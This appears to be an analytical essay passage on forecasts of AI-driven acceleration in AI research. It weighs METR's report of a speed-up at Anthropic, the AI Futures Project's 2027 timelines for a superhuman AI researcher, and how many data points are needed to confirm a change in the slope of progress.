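She then raises her guess to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both numbers are rough and people are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them.

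Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", take METR's report to mean that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 percent. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In 2025 he had considered a pace that proved too fast, so he has erred in both directions.

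The whole group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Before the report, their most bullish member gave this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
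| Straight-line extension of AI's "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extension of the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods extend a trend, so Hofstadter's objection applies to them as much as to Kurzweil's. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because most depend on data from one company.

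Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, considers METR's report strong evidence that companies will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The report made him much more confident in the first link. It changed his view of the second only slightly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments may still limit what extra labour adds once research is several times faster than today. He considers the third a little stronger, because progress also sped up in late 2025 for reasons other than AI. He concludes that the outcome "could still go either way".

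### How many readings a change of slope takes

A change of slope on a logarithmic chart is a real event, unlike a knee, because its date does not depend on the units. With enough data, anyone can test whether it happened.

A single jump is the most likely alternative explanation for an apparent change of slope. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's public models alone fit one jump, at the first Mythos model, with the old pace before and after. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's chart rule that out, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well.

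Counting readings helps here. Suppose that individual readings scatter around the true line by σ doublings, and that n of them are evenly spaced over L years after the change. If n is large, the standard error of the new slope, in doublings per year, is about

(σ / L) · √(12 / n)

Waiting twice as long halves the error, but halving it within the same period takes four times as many models. The next table shows how many readings are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in doubling time from six months to three, at the usual 5 percent significance level. It allows for a jump when the change occurs.

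| Time since the change | Readings scatter by half a doubling | Readings scatter by one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22 | 93 |
| 9 months | 9 | 40 |
| 12 months | 3 | 22 |

METR's error range for Opus 4.5 corresponds to a scatter of about half a doubling, and its range for Opus 4.6 to about one doubling. Some of that error affects all models alike because they attempt the same tasks, so it does not affect the slope. But the table assumes that the forecaster knows the old slope exactly and chose the date of the change before looking at the data. A forecaster who picks the date because the chart seems to bend there needs more readings. If a jump could be ruled out in advance, about a quarter as many readings would be enough.

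By this standard, the faster growth of time horizons since about 2023 is fairly well established. It has lasted for years, and METR's range for the doubling time since 2023 (107 to 161 days) is just below its range for the whole period on the original tasks (162 to 223 days). The speed-up at Anthropic is less certain because it covers one year and a handful of models. In dprkay's version of the chart, the AECI rises by 29 points a year. If the old pace was half that, the difference between a slope 2 times as steep and one 1.63 times as steep would be less than 3 points after six months. Two versions of what dprkay takes to be the same underlying model differ by more than 1.6 points.

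Even a confirmed change of slope would not show what caused it. More computing power, better data or a single good idea could speed up progress once, after which it would follow a new straight line, whereas strong feedback would make the slope keep rising. Lifland and colleagues have tried adding an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 times for May 2026 to their 1.7 times for November, but two points are too few to distinguish a single step from a continuing rise. If Anthropic were still progressing at about twice its old rate in late 2027, with AI doing far more of the research, the extra labour would only be keeping pace with harder problems. A rate three or four times the old one by then, without a matching rise in computing power, would make the case for an accelerating loop much stronger.
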